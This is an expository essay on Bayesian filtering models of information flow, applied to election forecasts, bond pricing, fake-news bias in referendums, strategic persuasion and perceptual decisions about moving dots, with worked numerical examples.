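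The outcome also depends on the rules for turning votes into power. Clinton won the popular vote in 2016 by 48.0% to 46.0%, about 51% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, and lost the election. If the share K needed to win is known in advance, one can adapt Brody's formula by subtracting ln(K/(1 − K)) from L₀. If Red needs 51% to win, a 52% poll a year out at σ = 0.2 gives a chance of 58%, down from 66% when the threshold is one half.

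Fry and Burke (2020), in *An options-pricing approach to election prediction*, come closest to a real trial. They applied a related formula, derived from option pricing rather than a model of information, to actual polls, and estimated the volatility from those polls. For 2016 their method put Clinton ahead in the popular vote throughout, but put Donald Trump ahead from July onwards once they converted votes into electoral-college votes with a regression on earlier elections. For the British election of 2017 it made a Conservative lead in votes almost certain and gave a roughly 40% chance that the party would miss a majority, which it did. These results depended heavily on the conversion from votes, though, and its estimated coefficients for the American elections were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fry, Hastings and Binner (2025), in *An options-pricing approach to forecasting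 the French presidential election*, extend the approach to France and add a model of how votes transfer between candidates.

Established forecasters also filter noisy observations, but the hidden signal they estimate is public opinion itself, with polls as noisy readings of it. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) describe the forecast they built for *The Economist*. It combines a prediction from income growth, presidential approval and incumbency with state and national polls, using a model of how opinion moves in each state, and it allows for some polling errors beyond sampling error. Treating opinion as the signal avoids the question of which candidate is correct. The forecast also lets economic conditions pull an early poll towards a more plausible result, which Brody's model cannot do. However, it does not explain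 why opinion moves, so it cannot represent a campaign's decision to speak or stay silent.

Counting how many winners each approach predicted correctly would hardly settle which is better. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) stress how hard it is to check forecast probabilities. Telling a true 66% probability from a true 53% by results alone would take more than fifty comparable elections, or over two hundred years of American presidential elections.

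## An investment whose outcome is revealed on a known date

Unlike voters, who never find out which candidate was the better choice, bondholders eventually learn exactly what their bond was worth. A company that sells a five-year bond promises to pay, say, £100 on a fixed date, and on that date it either pays or defaults. Brody, Hughston and Macrina developed their theory of asset prices around this case. Their *Beyond Hazard Rates* (2022), a chapter that first appeared as a paper in 2007, defines a default as a failure to make an agreed payment, whereas many older models treated it as an event whose timing could not be predicted from any information.

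X is now the payout and T is the date of payment. Until then, investors observe

ξ(t) = σXt + β(t).

The noise β is a Brownian bridge, a random movement that starts at zero and returns to zero at time T. Its variance is t(T − t)/T, which for a five-year bond rises from 0 to 1.25 after two and a half years and then falls back to 0. *Modelling Information Flows in Financial Markets* (2010) explains that the variance rises because the opening price already reflects everything investors know and new stories start to circulate afterwards. It falls because the payout becomes public on the payment date, which ends any rumours about it. Other kinds of noise would also vanish at time T, and Brody, Davis and colleagues (2008) say in *Informed Traders* that they chose the bridge for simplicity and tractability.

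### A rate that grows without limit

The bridge model is a disguised case of the varying-rate filter from the election campaign. One can build a Brownian bridge from an ordinary Brownian motion B:

β(t) = (T − t) ∫₀ᵗ dB(s)/(T − s).

Now divide ξ(t) by the time remaining, T − t, and multiply each change in the result by T − t. This gives

(T − t) d[ξ(t)/(T − t)] = [σT/(T − t)] X dt + dB(t).

Investors can calculate the left-hand side from what they have seen. The right-hand side is an information process with ordinary Brownian noise and the rate

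ν(t) = σT/(T − t).

The weighted total of the news, M(t), is then σTξ(t)/(T − t), and V(t), the total of the squared rate, is σ²tT/(T − t). Putting both into the election filter gives the posterior that Brody and colleagues obtain directly from Bayes' rule:

P(X = xᵢ | everything heard up to t) = pᵢ exp[(T/(T − t))(σxᵢξ(t) − ½σ²xᵢ²t)] / Σⱼ pⱼ exp[(T/(T − t))(σxⱼξ(t) − ½σ²xⱼ²t)].

Unlike the voter, who had to keep a weighted total, a bondholder needs only the latest value of ξ and the date.

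The price is the expected payout under this posterior, multiplied by a discount factor for the interest an investor could earn elsewhere until T. The probabilities are "risk-neutral", meaning they make prices equal to discounted expected payouts. Investors who dislike risk pay less than the discounted payout they expect, so bonds that trade as if they had a 20% chance of default may default less often than that.

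For example, a five-year bond that pays £100 or nothing, with an 80% prior probability of payment, σ = 0.5 and interest at 2% a year, sells for £72.39 today. If ξ is 1.25 after two and a half years, the probability of payment is 88% and the price is £83.90. If ξ is 0 at that time, the probability is 68% and the price is £64.84.

The next table gives the median probability of payment as time passes, depending on what the company will in fact do.

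| Years passed | Rate ν | Median belief if the company will pay | Median belief if it will default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 82% | 77% |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 88% | 68% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 98% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 5.00 | 99.9% | 1.4% |

With the traveller's Brownian noise and the same σ, the median belief in a company that will default would still be 68% after all five years. With the bridge noise, it reaches 68% halfway through. V(t) then grows without limit as the payment date approaches, which forces the posterior to 0 or 1 by that date.

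This certainty comes mostly from the shrinking noise. Brody and colleagues also let σ vary, and then ν(t) equals σ(t) plus the total of σ so far divided by the time remaining. If σ is 0.5 for four years and then drops to zero because the company stops releasing information, ν is still 4 six months before payment, compared with 5 if the company had continued. Investors go on learning because the rumours around the old news keep fading as the payment date approaches. The model makes it almost impossible for a company to look sound until its last week and then fail to pay, although this does happen to real companies.

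### How much the price moves

The probability of payment π moves only on surprises, as the traveller's did, and a surprise dW changes it by ν(t)π(1 − π)dW. Because ν(t) rises as the date approaches, the price becomes more sensitive to surprises, unless π is already close to 0 or 1. If our bond still has an 80% probability of payment with one year left, its volatility should be five times what it was at 80% on the first day. One could check this against bonds whose outcome stayed uncertain until late.

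Faster information, meaning a higher σ, makes the price move earlier without increasing the expected sum of its squared movements. Apart from interest, the price starts at 80 and must end at 0 or 100, and nobody can forecast its direction along the way, so this sum equals the variance of the payout whatever σ is. Brody and Law (2010), in *Asset pricing with random information flow*, found the same pattern when they averaged 5,000 simulated paths. Volatility at σ = 0.9 began above volatility at σ = 0.5 and later fell below it. This qualifies the conclusion by Brody and colleagues that faster information makes markets more volatile, so that better communications or stronger regulation may increase market risk.

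The standard model of share prices, which Black and Scholes used, is a special case. Brody and colleagues obtain it by letting X be normally distributed with variance 1, making the payout an exponential function of X, and setting σ to 1/√T. The variance of X given the news is then (T − t)/T. Its decline cancels the growth in ν, so the volatility is constant.

The model can produce the unpredictable changes in volatility seen in real markets if the payout depends on several hidden factors. Suppose a bond pays £100 only if the company's main customer and its bank both survive, that their survival is independent, and that news about the bank arrives at twice the rate of news about the customer. An undiscounted price of £40 could mean an 80% chance of survival for the customer and 50% for the bank, or the reverse. Volatility is about 60% higher in the first case, because the bank's survival is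 more uncertain and news about it arrives faster. Brody and colleagues suggest that the specific form of this effect might allow a test of the theory.

### When investors do not know the rate

So far investors have known σ, which is hard to believe. Brody and Law point out that the overall rate combines the rates of many separate sources, and that nobody measures those. The simplest repair is to let σ be unknown but fixed. It takes one of m values σₖ with prior probabilities qₖ, and investors treat the pair of payout and rate as the hidden variable. Each pair has the prior probability pᵢqₖ, and summing over the rates gives

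Given all the information received up to time t, the probability that the payout X equals xᵢ is Σₖ pᵢqₖ exp[(T/(T − t))(σₖxᵢξ(t) − ½σₖ²xᵢ²t)], divided by the sum of the same terms over all payouts and rates.

With n possible payouts and m possible rates, the denominator has n × m terms instead of n. Our bond has two payouts and two possible rates, which gives four terms, and the two zero-payout terms differ only in their weights. The filter is still tractable because ξ(t) and the date remain sufficient statistics.

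Suppose an investor thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Halfway through the bond's life, ξ = 1.25 raises the probability of payment to 86%, compared with 88% if the investor knew that σ was 0.5. The difference is larger for bad news. ξ = −1 lowers the probability to 56% instead of 44%. A low reading is weak evidence against payment if the rate might be low, because then even a sound company would produce little signal. In Brody and Law's simulations, uncertainty about the rate also slows learning and dampens volatility. They find that the model is sensitive to the choice of σ until about two thirds of the way through the bond's life, so an investor who assumes the wrong rate would make the largest errors before then.

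On the payment date investors know only σX, the product of the rate σ and the payout X, which can leave the payout ambiguous. If the payout is 0, 0.5 or 1 and the rate is 0.5 or 1, a product of 0.5 could mean half payment at the high rate or full payment at the low rate. To rule out this ambiguity, the products belonging to different payouts must not overlap. A continuous σ can meet this condition, and for a bond that pays 1 or 0, any range of positive rates meets it. Brody and Law exclude the ambiguous combinations but infer that σ cannot be a continuous variable, which is a stronger restriction than necessary.

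Brody and Law also report that some volatility remains until almost the end, which they interpret as last-minute surprises. Their proof that belief converges to the truth makes this doubtful. In their example of a five-year bond with rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the chance that belief favours the wrong outcome with 18 days left is below one in ten million. They mention numerical problems at the very end of the calculation, which probably produced the apparent surprises.

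A rate that changes unpredictably during the bond's life is a harder problem, since the hidden variable then moves.

### Noise with jumps

Brody notes that noise need not be normally distributed or simply added to the signal, referring to a 2013 paper with Hughston and Yang. *Lévy Random Bridges and the Modelling of Financial Information* (Hoyle, Hughston and Macrina, 2009) extends the bridge to Lévy processes. These are random movements whose changes over separate intervals are independent, with a distribution that depends only on the length of the interval. Brownian motion is one example, but most others jump, which suits news because it often arrives in lumps. The paper fixes the end point of such a process at the payout, so that ξ(T) = X.

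The filter takes three lines to derive. Let f(s, y) be the probability density that the process moves by y in a time s. Given that it ends at xᵢ, the density of its being at y at time t is f(t, y) f(T − t, xᵢ − y) / f(T, xᵢ). The factor f(t, y) is the same for every payout and cancels, which leaves

P(X = xᵢ | ξ(t) = y) ∝ pᵢ f(T − t, xᵢ − y) / f(T, xᵢ).

So the formula is explicit whenever f is. This covers the Brownian case, the gamma process (which only moves upwards, in jumps of many sizes), the Poisson process (which counts events) and the stable-½ process (which also jumps only upwards, occasionally by enormous amounts). In *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models*, Goria, Mengütürk and colleagues (2025) explain how to simulate the three jump processes, but they aim to generate images and test only the Brownian version.

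*Information-based models for finance and insurance* (2010) applies these bridges to cash flows about which information arrives only in jumps. Suppose an insurer's total claims for a year will be either £1 million or £2 million, with equal prior probability, and that claims accumulate like a gamma process. If the process has an average jump activity of 4 over the year, the posterior weight of a total x at mid-year, with y claimed so far, is (x − y)/x³. With £0.8 million claimed, the weights are 0.2 for the lower total and 0.15 for the higher, so the lower total has a probability of 57%. With £1.1 million claimed, the lower total is impossible. One large claim can therefore rule out the lower total before the year ends, whereas under Brownian noise no reading could rule out either total before the end.

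The model can also drop the assumption of a known payment date. *Credit Risk, Market Sentiment and Randomly-Timed Default* (2010) makes the time of default the hidden variable, and the Brownian movement of the price again arises from the flow of news about when default will occur.

### Evidence from market prices

Nobody can observe σ, but option prices depend on it, so an analyst can work backwards from the price of a traded option to the σ that investors seem to assume. Ignoring interest, the right to buy our bond for £80 halfway through its life is worth £6.78 if σ = 0.5 and £11.78 if σ = 1, because the option is more valuable when the bond's price is likely to have moved.

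With a constant σ, a single option price determines the model's only free parameter. Brody and Law acknowledge that the original version cannot fit a "volatility surface", the full set of prices for options with different purchase prices and dates. Their version with an unknown rate is more flexible, and they display a surface for rates of 0.3 and 2.7, but they generated it from the model rather than fitting it to market prices.

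Brody makes the strongest claim of empirical success in *Mathematical Politics*, where he writes that models of this kind fitted market data better than those of many mainstream investment banks, and with fewer parameters. He cites Ewan Mackie's Imperial College London thesis, *Rational Term-Structure Models and Geometric Levy Martingales* (2012, though Brody dates it to 2011). Mackie calibrated two models to the market prices of options, but no bank's model or parameter count appears in the abstract, so the abstract does not support Brody's comparison.

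The thesis also addresses a different problem, modelling interest rates with bonds that are certain to pay. *Rational Term Structure Models with Geometric Lévy Martingales* (Mackie, 2010), a set of conference slides on joint work with Hughston and Brody, gives the formulas. The price of a bond is a ratio of two integrals, and in the Brownian version each contains the exponential from the traveller's filter, with a quantity linked to the bond's maturity in place of X. Despite this similarity, the noise is not a bridge and no payout is revealed at T. In the slides' simulations, the Brownian model needs one number beyond today's interest rates, while the model based on variance-gamma, a process that jumps, needs four.

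Hammond (2019), in a dissertation at the University of Cape Town, calibrated two related interest-rate models to the South African market. The version with one source of randomness could not reproduce the "smile" in the prices of caps and floors, which are options that limit how far an interest rate can rise or fall. In a smile, options with limits far from the current rate imply a higher volatility than options with limits close to it. A version with two sources of randomness did better. This is mild evidence against the simplest models of the wider family, but it does not test the bridge model.

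Even a good fit would be little evidence that prices really come from filtering. Brody and colleagues prove a converse to their main result. If beliefs about a payout evolve according to the bridge model's equations, one can always construct a signal and an independent bridge noise that would have produced them. Similarly, Black–Scholes prices are identical whether or not one explains them through information. Testing this explanation would require a separate measure of the news, such as the dates of company reports, and a check that volatility follows it.

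### One receiver for a whole market

The model assumes that everyone in the market sees the same news and has the same posterior, so nobody would trade on a difference of opinion. Since the price always rises with ξ, anyone can work out ξ from the price. In our example, an outsider who sees a price of £83.90 halfway through can infer that ξ = 1.25. Reading the news therefore gives no advantage over watching the price, and nobody has a reason to pay for research, even though research is part of what ξ is supposed to contain.

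*Informed Traders* adds one investor who sees a second noisy stream about the same payout. Suppose this stream has σ = 0.5, like the market's, and independent noise. The trader's combined rate is then about 0.71. If the company is going to default, the trader's median belief in payment halfway to the payout date is 53%, while the market's is 68%. The bond therefore looks overpriced to the trader, who can sell it. Brody and colleagues measure the trader's advantage by how much further the trader's uncertainty falls on average than the market's, and they construct trading strategies that profit from it. But their trader is too small to affect the price, so the model leaves out how private knowledge becomes public.

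Investors also differ in how much risk they will bear. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that changing attitudes to risk move prices, as news does, but they take those attitudes as given. If frightened investors sell and our bond falls from £72 to £65, the filter will treat the fall as bad news about the company. *Continuous Equilibrium in Affine and Information-Based Capital Asset Pricing Models* (2012) compares the equilibrium price of a similar bond under higher and lower risk aversion. Changing the risk aversion shifts the starting price, and the shift is smaller at σ = 0.2 than at σ = 0.5. An analyst who infers σ from prices while holding risk aversion fixed may therefore attribute to information a price movement caused by fear.

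Brody points out in *Mathematical Politics* that two people who read the same article may start from different priors, so the article contains a different amount of information for each of them. He describes the choice of whose information to use in the calculation as an open mathematical problem. This matters less for a bond than for a political question, because both readers will see the same payout on the same day. Until then, a single posterior can only represent some average of their beliefs, and an average of two Bayesian posteriors does not generally change as one Bayesian's would.

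## A referendum in which false reports add a hidden bias

In the cases so far, the noise has averaged zero and nobody has tried to mislead the receiver. In a referendum, some of the people who supply the news want a particular result. Brody and Meier add their contribution to the information process as a third term:

η(t) = σXt + B(t) + F(t).

X is 1 if Yes is the better answer and 0 if No is, B(t) is Brownian noise, and F(t) is the running total of false reports. Voters see only η. Brody and Meier call F fake news if its average differs from zero. They proposed this definition in 2018, after a House of Commons committee had heard that the term had no agreed definition.

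The definition depends on bias because invented stories that favour Yes as often as No only add noise, so voters still reach the truth, but later. A bias does damage only when voters do not suspect it, because they can subtract one they know about.

This definition does not depend on intent. A newspaper that consistently overstates the cost of a Yes vote by honest mistake has the same effect on readers as one that does so deliberately. *A game of information* (Brody, 2026) reserves the word disinformation for deliberate bias and counts genuine misunderstandings as noise, but misunderstandings that always err in the same direction do not average out to zero.

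One false report rarely changes a decision. In his 2022 paper, Brody returns to the message of 0.73 that left the traveller 99.68% sure of the underground. A hidden bias of −0.093 in that message would raise the probability of the bus only from 0.32% to 3.2%. False reports repeated every day are more dangerous because their effects accumulate.

### How large a bias defeats learning

Suppose that the false reports arrive at a constant rate, so that F(t) = μt, and that voters do not suspect them. They put η into the ordinary filter, which gives them the log-odds L(t) = L(0) + ση(t) − ½σ²t in favour of Yes. If Yes is in fact better, η(t) = σt + μt + B(t), and therefore

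L(t) = L(0) + σ(½σ + μ)t + σB(t).

If Yes is better, the log-odds normally drift towards Yes at a rate of ½σ². A negative μ slows this drift, and reverses it when μ is below −σ/2. Because the noise grows only like √t, belief then converges on certainty in the wrong answer, whatever the prior was. If No is better, the same happens when μ exceeds σ/2. When the bias towards the wrong answer is exactly half the information rate σ, the log-odds have no drift and voters never settle.

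False reports tilt the observed path. Once they move its slope past the halfway point between 0 and σ, the path lies closer to the line expected under the wrong answer. Brody writes in the 2022 paper that a bias greater than the information rate is sufficient, which is true, but any bias greater than half that rate is enough. A bias equal to the full rate cancels the signal, so voters see exactly what they would see if the other answer were right.

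The next table shows the chance that an unaware voter with an even prior favours the right answer, with σ = 1.

| Bias against the right answer | After 4 units of time | After 10 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 0.1% |

Brody and Yuasa (2025), in *How fake news can turn against its spreader*, describe another way to mislead voters, by secretly changing the information-flow rate. They point out that voters become overconfident if the true rate σ′ is lower than the rate σ they assume. If Yes is better, the log-odds of Yes drift at the rate σσ′ − ½σ², which is negative when σ′ is below σ/2. An official body that suppressed more than half of the evidence for Yes could therefore convince unsuspecting voters that No was right, without publishing anything false.

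With more than two options, an unaware voter ends up certain of the option whose number is closest to X + μ/σ. Suppose that five parties stand at positions 1 to 5 on the political spectrum, that the party at 3 is the best choice, and that the party at 4 spreads false reports. A bias between 0.5σ and 1.5σ leads unaware voters to choose the party at 4, but a larger one leads them to choose the party at 5. Brody and Yuasa call this the overshoot effect. Their example, which they admit is only an anecdote, is the British Conservative government's messages about migration before the 2024 election, after which voters turned to Reform UK.

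### Three kinds of voter

Brody and Meier distinguish voters by what they know about F. Unaware voters do not consider that reports might be false, so they apply the ordinary filter to η. Fully informed voters know F exactly, subtract it, and apply the filter to what remains. Brody and Meier regard these voters as an idealisation, since hardly anyone could identify every false item. Suspicious voters know that false reports may be circulating and know their direction and strength, but not when they began.

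Suspicious voters face the hardest calculation. Let τ be the unknown time at which the false reports start, so that F(t) is zero before τ and μ(t − τ) after it. Statisticians have studied the detection of such changes since the 1950s, usually in a process that is pure noise until the change. Here the voter has to detect the change while also estimating X.

These two estimates cannot be made separately. If η starts to climb, the reason may be that Yes is better or that somebody has started to spread false reports in favour of Yes, and evidence for one explanation is evidence against the other. Suppose that σ = μ = 1, that the voter follows the news for two months, and that false reports either begin in the second month or never begin, with equal probability. The prior for X is also even. If η rises by 0.1 in the first month and 1.1 in the second, the four possible explanations have these probabilities:

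| | No false reports | False reports in month two |
|---|---|---|
| No is better | 21% | 37% |
| Yes is better | 25% | 17% |

The suspicious voter gives Yes a 42% probability of being the better option, while an unaware voter would give it 55%. The probability that false reports have begun is 65% if No is better and 40% if Yes is better. A voter therefore cannot work out when the false reports began before considering which option is better.

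For a general starting time, each pair of an answer xᵢ and a date u receives the weight

pᵢ f(u) exp(∫₀ᵗ h(s) dη(s) − ½ ∫₀ᵗ h(s)² ds),

where f is the prior density of the starting time, and h(s) is the slope that the pair predicts: σxᵢ before u and σxᵢ + μ afterwards. This is the likelihood from the traveller's filter with a slope that changes once. Squaring h produces the term σxᵢμ(t − u), which contains both unknowns and ties them together. Adding up the weights over all dates gives the probability of each answer.

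The suspicious voter's odds for Yes are the unaware voter's odds multiplied by the average of exp(−σμ(t − τ)). This average covers the starting times τ that would be plausible if No were better, and a start that has not yet happened counts as exp(0) = 1.

Brody and Meier assume that τ follows an exponential distribution, so false reports that have not yet begun are equally likely to begin at any moment. If the bias is constant once it starts, the filter is tractable because the voter only has to track four probabilities, one for each cell of the table above. Each new report updates them by Bayes' rule, and in every short interval a fixed fraction of the probability moves from "not started" to "started". If the influence of a false report fades with time, its age matters as well. The voter must then add up the weights over all possible start dates, which a computer can do, but the sum cannot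 be reduced to a few running numbers.

### What the simulations assume

Brody and Meier ran three simulations. In the last two, a false report of age u adds μu·exp(−αu) to F, so its influence grows at first and then fades.

| Simulation | σ | μ | Fading rate α | Average false reports per unit of time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum with one false campaign | 0.3 | 0.5 | none | starts after 1/3 on average | Unaware voters move just over 2 points towards Yes |
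| Two-candidate race, 100,000 runs | 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | False reports reverse the result in about 30% of runs |
| One million individual voters, 1,000 runs | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | The better-placed candidate's lead shrinks |

Brody and Meier describe the parameters as arbitrary or illustrative, and did not measure any of them. The 2 points and the 30% follow from those choices, and they note that stronger or more frequent false reports would raise the 30%.

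The referendum result is easy to check by hand. In the simulation, No is the better answer and the false campaign starts at time 0.4. By a vote at time 1, F has reached 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which adds σF = 0.09 to the log-odds of Yes. Near 50%, that raises the probability of Yes by 2.25 points. The shift was just enough to give Yes a majority among unaware voters, while fully informed voters chose No.

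Suspicious voters came close to the fully informed ones, and Brody and Meier conclude that merely knowing about possible fake news is a powerful antidote, but their settings suggest more caution. With so weak a bias and so much noise, η carries little information about when the false campaign began, so suspicious voters mostly subtract what they expected in advance. They expected F to average 0.34 by time 1, and it was 0.30. If nobody had spread false reports, they would have subtracted about as much and ended up roughly 2.5 points too low for Yes. Brody and Meier's simulation also shows a smaller version of this error, with suspicious voters overcompensating before the false campaign starts.

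These voters know a great deal, including the strength of the bias and how quickly it fades. Brody and Meier report preliminary simulations in which modest errors in the prior did little damage, and they suggest treating the bias's strength as unknown in future work. In *Mathematical Politics*, Brody argues that fact-checkers could help more by publishing statistics on all their findings than by giving verdicts on single stories. Such statistics would show how common false stories are and which side they favour, but not how far each one moves belief, which the filter also needs.

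In the two-candidate race, a rough calculation again reproduces the published figure. At time 1 the fading reports add up to about 0.77 on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This is enough to reverse the result in about 28% of campaigns, or more than half of those the targeted candidate would otherwise have won. Whether a persistent attack succeeds depends on the date of the vote, although Brody and Meier warn that it will succeed unless somebody acts against it. Because the reports fade, their total levels off at about 0.8, while the evidence for the truth keeps growing. Voters who could listen for more than five times as long would on average recover.

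Brody and Meier draw the release times at random and leave open when a spreader would choose to release a false report. For unaware voters and a constant σ, a single fading report adds most to the log-odds on polling day if it appears 1/α before the vote, because its influence takes that long to peak. With the settings of the two-candidate race, that is when a fifth of the campaign remains, and the gain is about one point.

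In the simulation with individual voters, the false reports portray the candidate who would otherwise win as ill, dishonest and more conservative, and the rival as the opposite. Averaged over the runs, the race becomes much closer among unaware voters, while suspicious voters correct for most of the effect.

### When two sources share their rumours

Most voters follow more than one source. Brody and Yuasa consider a genuine source with rate σ₁ and a contaminated one with rate σ₂, whose noises have correlation ρ. The previous formula for the merged rate σ still applies, and the log-odds of a voter who follows both and suspects nothing are

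L(t) = L(0) + w₁ξ₁(t) + w₂ξ₂(t) − ½σ²t, with w₁ = (σ₁ − ρσ₂)/(1 − ρ²) and w₂ = (σ₂ − ρσ₁)/(1 − ρ²).

If σ₂ is smaller than ρσ₁, the weight w₂ is negative, so a report in the contaminated source that favours Yes makes the voter less inclined towards Yes.

For example, let the rates be 1 and 0.3 and the correlation 0.5. The weights are then 1.13 and −0.27. If the weaker source adds a bias of 0.5 in favour of Yes, it lowers the log-odds of Yes by 0.13 per unit of time for a voter who follows both sources. After four units, this alone would move an undecided voter from 50% to 37%. The same bias would move an undecided voter who follows only the weaker source from 50% to 65%.

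The voter who follows both sources uses the weaker one to gauge the rumours. It carries little signal, so when it reads high, rumours favourable to Yes are probably circulating. The stronger source probably contains some of the same rumours, so the voter marks it down. False reports in the weaker source look like rumours, so the voter marks down the stronger source for them too, even though it doesn't contain them.

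Brody and Yuasa conclude that a strong, clear message can be a better response to false reports than denying them. In the example, the genuine source reverses the effect of the false reports once its rate exceeds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. They acknowledge that the method fails for people who follow only the contaminated source, that no single source controls the correlation, and that the correlation would be hard to estimate in practice.

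This last difficulty is serious because the effect exists only if voters know the correlation and use it. Voters who treat the two noises as independent give the sources weights of 1 and 0.3, and the bias then works as its spreader intended. Voters who know the correlation have no good reason to remain unaware of the bias. The difference ξ₁/σ₁ − ξ₂/σ₂ does not contain X, so it should be pure noise, and a steady drift in it reveals that one of the sources is biased. In the example, the drift would exceed twice the standard deviation of the noise after about 13 units of time. Brody and Yuasa discard a multiple of this difference because it gives no information about X, but it is the best evidence available about the false reports.

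### Senders who plan and voters who expect it

A spreader who understands the formula can also adapt. In *A game of information*, Brody models the sources as rival campaigns. Each chooses its rate in advance, up to a maximum of 1, without knowing the other's choice. As before, the leader wants a low merged rate and the challenger a high one.

Positive correlation between the noises changes the earlier advice that a leader should say nothing, even without false reports. If the correlation ρ is positive but below about 0.71, the leader's best rate is ρ, because a source that carries only shared rumours raises the merged rate. With ρ = 0.5 and the rival at full rate, the square of the merged rate is 1.33 if the leader's source carries no signal and 1 if the leader chooses a rate of 0.5.

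Brody then allows the trailing campaign to add a bias. The best direction for the bias follows the sign of w₂, so if the bias would backfire, the campaign reverses it. In the example above, the weaker source would publish false reports against Yes to help Yes. This undermines the advice to defeat false reports by raising σ₁ alone. But the reversed reports also push the source's loyal followers away from Yes, so with the example's weights, the reversal helps the campaign only if more than about 53% of the audience follows both sources.

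Brody's public remains unaware of the bias, whereas economists who study persuasion usually assume that receivers understand the sender's motives. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) analyse a single report from a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be high but is penalised for departing from the literal truth. Suppose that the quantity being reported has variance 1, that the sender knows it exactly, that imprecise language adds noise that also has variance 1, and that the penalty is half the square of the departure. The sender then exaggerates by 0.5 on average. The receiver expects this and subtracts 0.5, so the exaggeration does not change the average estimate. The sender exaggerates anyway, because the receiver would also subtract 0.5 from an honest report and so underestimate the quantity on average. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the average exaggeration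 grows to 5, and the receiver subtracts 5.

Like fully informed voters, these receivers remove the bias, but they do so by reasoning about the sender's incentives instead of checking each report, so they need to know those incentives. When Bertomeu and Cheynel extend the model to let the sender's benefit vary in a way the receiver cannot see, the exaggeration adds noise to the report. Voters can discount a named campaign in this way much more easily than an anonymous account posing as a neighbour, so Brody and Meier's hidden bias is more plausible for covert sources.

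Recent models in continuous time also assume that receivers know how the sender operates. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026), evidence about a yes-or-no question arrives as a signal in Brownian noise. The sender publicly commits to a reporting policy, which may blur or delay the evidence, and decides when to stop. Delay carries an increasing penalty. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that the sender does best to publish all the evidence and persuade only by choosing when to stop.

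A sender can gain a lot just by choosing when to stop publishing evidence. Suppose the receiver's belief in the favourable answer starts at 50%, and the receiver acts in the sender's favour if that belief is two thirds or above. A sender who publishes everything until the belief reaches either two thirds or 10% gets the favourable decision about 71% of the time, even though the evidence is honest, the receiver makes no mistake and the favourable answer is true only half the time. A referendum has a fixed date, so a campaign would have to stop publishing once it was ahead.

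The theorem requires that the sender know no more about the answer than the evidence so far reveals, and that the public never learn faster than it would from the raw evidence. Urgun and Whitmeyer show that the second condition matters by constructing an exception in which a sender with a tight deadline can gain by staying silent, reducing the accumulated evidence to a single verdict on which side it favours, and then releasing that verdict quickly. They also let the receiver stop early, and find that under a stricter limit on the speed of learning, full transparency leaves both sides at least as well off.

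Aïd, Bonesini and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering*, note that most models of persuasion over time assume short-sighted receivers. The receivers in their model plan ahead, but the sender chooses the precision of the information only once, at the start. They leave open the case in which the sender keeps adjusting the precision, as a campaign does when it reacts to each week's polls.

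*Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) comes closer to such a contest. Two players push a shared quantity in opposite directions, and each sees it only through private noise, so every push also changes what the opponent believes and does next. Babichenko calculates the value to each player of moving the opponent's beliefs. This value is zero when a player's actions cannot affect the opponent's signals. Both players gain from pooling their information, and they gain about ten times as much when their goals conflict as when their goals agree. Babichenko attributes most of the gain under conflicting goals to the players no longer trying to manipulate each other.

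## Moving dots whose reliability changes while people watch

An analyst can look up whether a bond paid, but cannot observe the rate at which news about it reached investors. Psychologists avoid this problem with a task that lets them set both the correct answer and the quality of the information. An observer watches a cloud of moving dots and reports whether they are moving mainly left or right. A few hundredths of a second after a dot appears, the computer either shifts it in the chosen direction or replaces it with a dot in a random place. The probability of a shift is called the coherence. At 50% coherence the direction is obvious, while at 3% the screen looks much like television static.

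In the filter, X is 1 if the dots move to the right and 0 if they move to the left. The coherence sets the information-flow rate σ, and the randomly placed dots supply part of the noise. The observer's nervous system adds more noise, which the experimenter cannot set and has to estimate from behaviour. Centring the information process gives x(t) = ξ(t) − ½σt, which on average climbs at the rate σ/2 if the dots move right and falls at the same rate if they move left. With an even prior, the log-odds of "right" are L = σx. Psychologists call such a process, together with a rule for stopping it, a drift-diffusion model.

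### When to stop looking

The traveller and the voter had to act at a set time, but an observer of the dots can often answer at any moment. Suppose the observer answers "right" as soon as L reaches a threshold A, and "left" as soon as it reaches −A. At that moment, the observer's probability for the chosen direction is 1/(1 + e^(−A)). Since the filter's probabilities are correct, this is also the share of correct answers.

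Like the traveller's, the observer's log-odds drift towards the truth at the rate σ²/2, so by the time the observer stops they have moved, on average, σ²/2 times the mean time. They end at A in the trials that the observer gets right and at −A in the others, which makes the average movement A tanh(A/2). Equating the two gives

mean time = (2A/σ²) tanh(A/2).

For 90% accuracy, A = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and tanh(A/2) = 0.8, so the mean time is about 3.5/σ². An observer who fixed the viewing time in advance would need 6.6/σ² for the same accuracy. Stopping early when the evidence happens to be clear therefore saves almost half the time on average.

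*The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions* (Bitzer and Kiebel, 2015) reproduces results from two monkeys that made 15,937 such decisions, at coherences that changed unpredictably from trial to trial. The next table compares these results with a simple calculation that assumes a fixed threshold on x, a rate σ proportional to the coherence, and the 200 milliseconds that Bitzer and Kiebel allow for everything other than deciding.

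| Coherence | Correct answers | Calculated | Mean reaction time | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 63% | 63% | 613 ms | 640 ms |
| 6.4% | 76% | 75% | 590 ms | 611 ms |
| 9% | 79% | 82% | 580 ms | 579 ms |
| 12% | 89% | 88% | 535 ms | 540 ms |
| 25.6% | 99% | 99% | 440 ms | 402 ms |

With only two fitted numbers, the calculation comes within 3 percentage points and 40 milliseconds everywhere, but its times are too long for weak motion and too short for strong motion.

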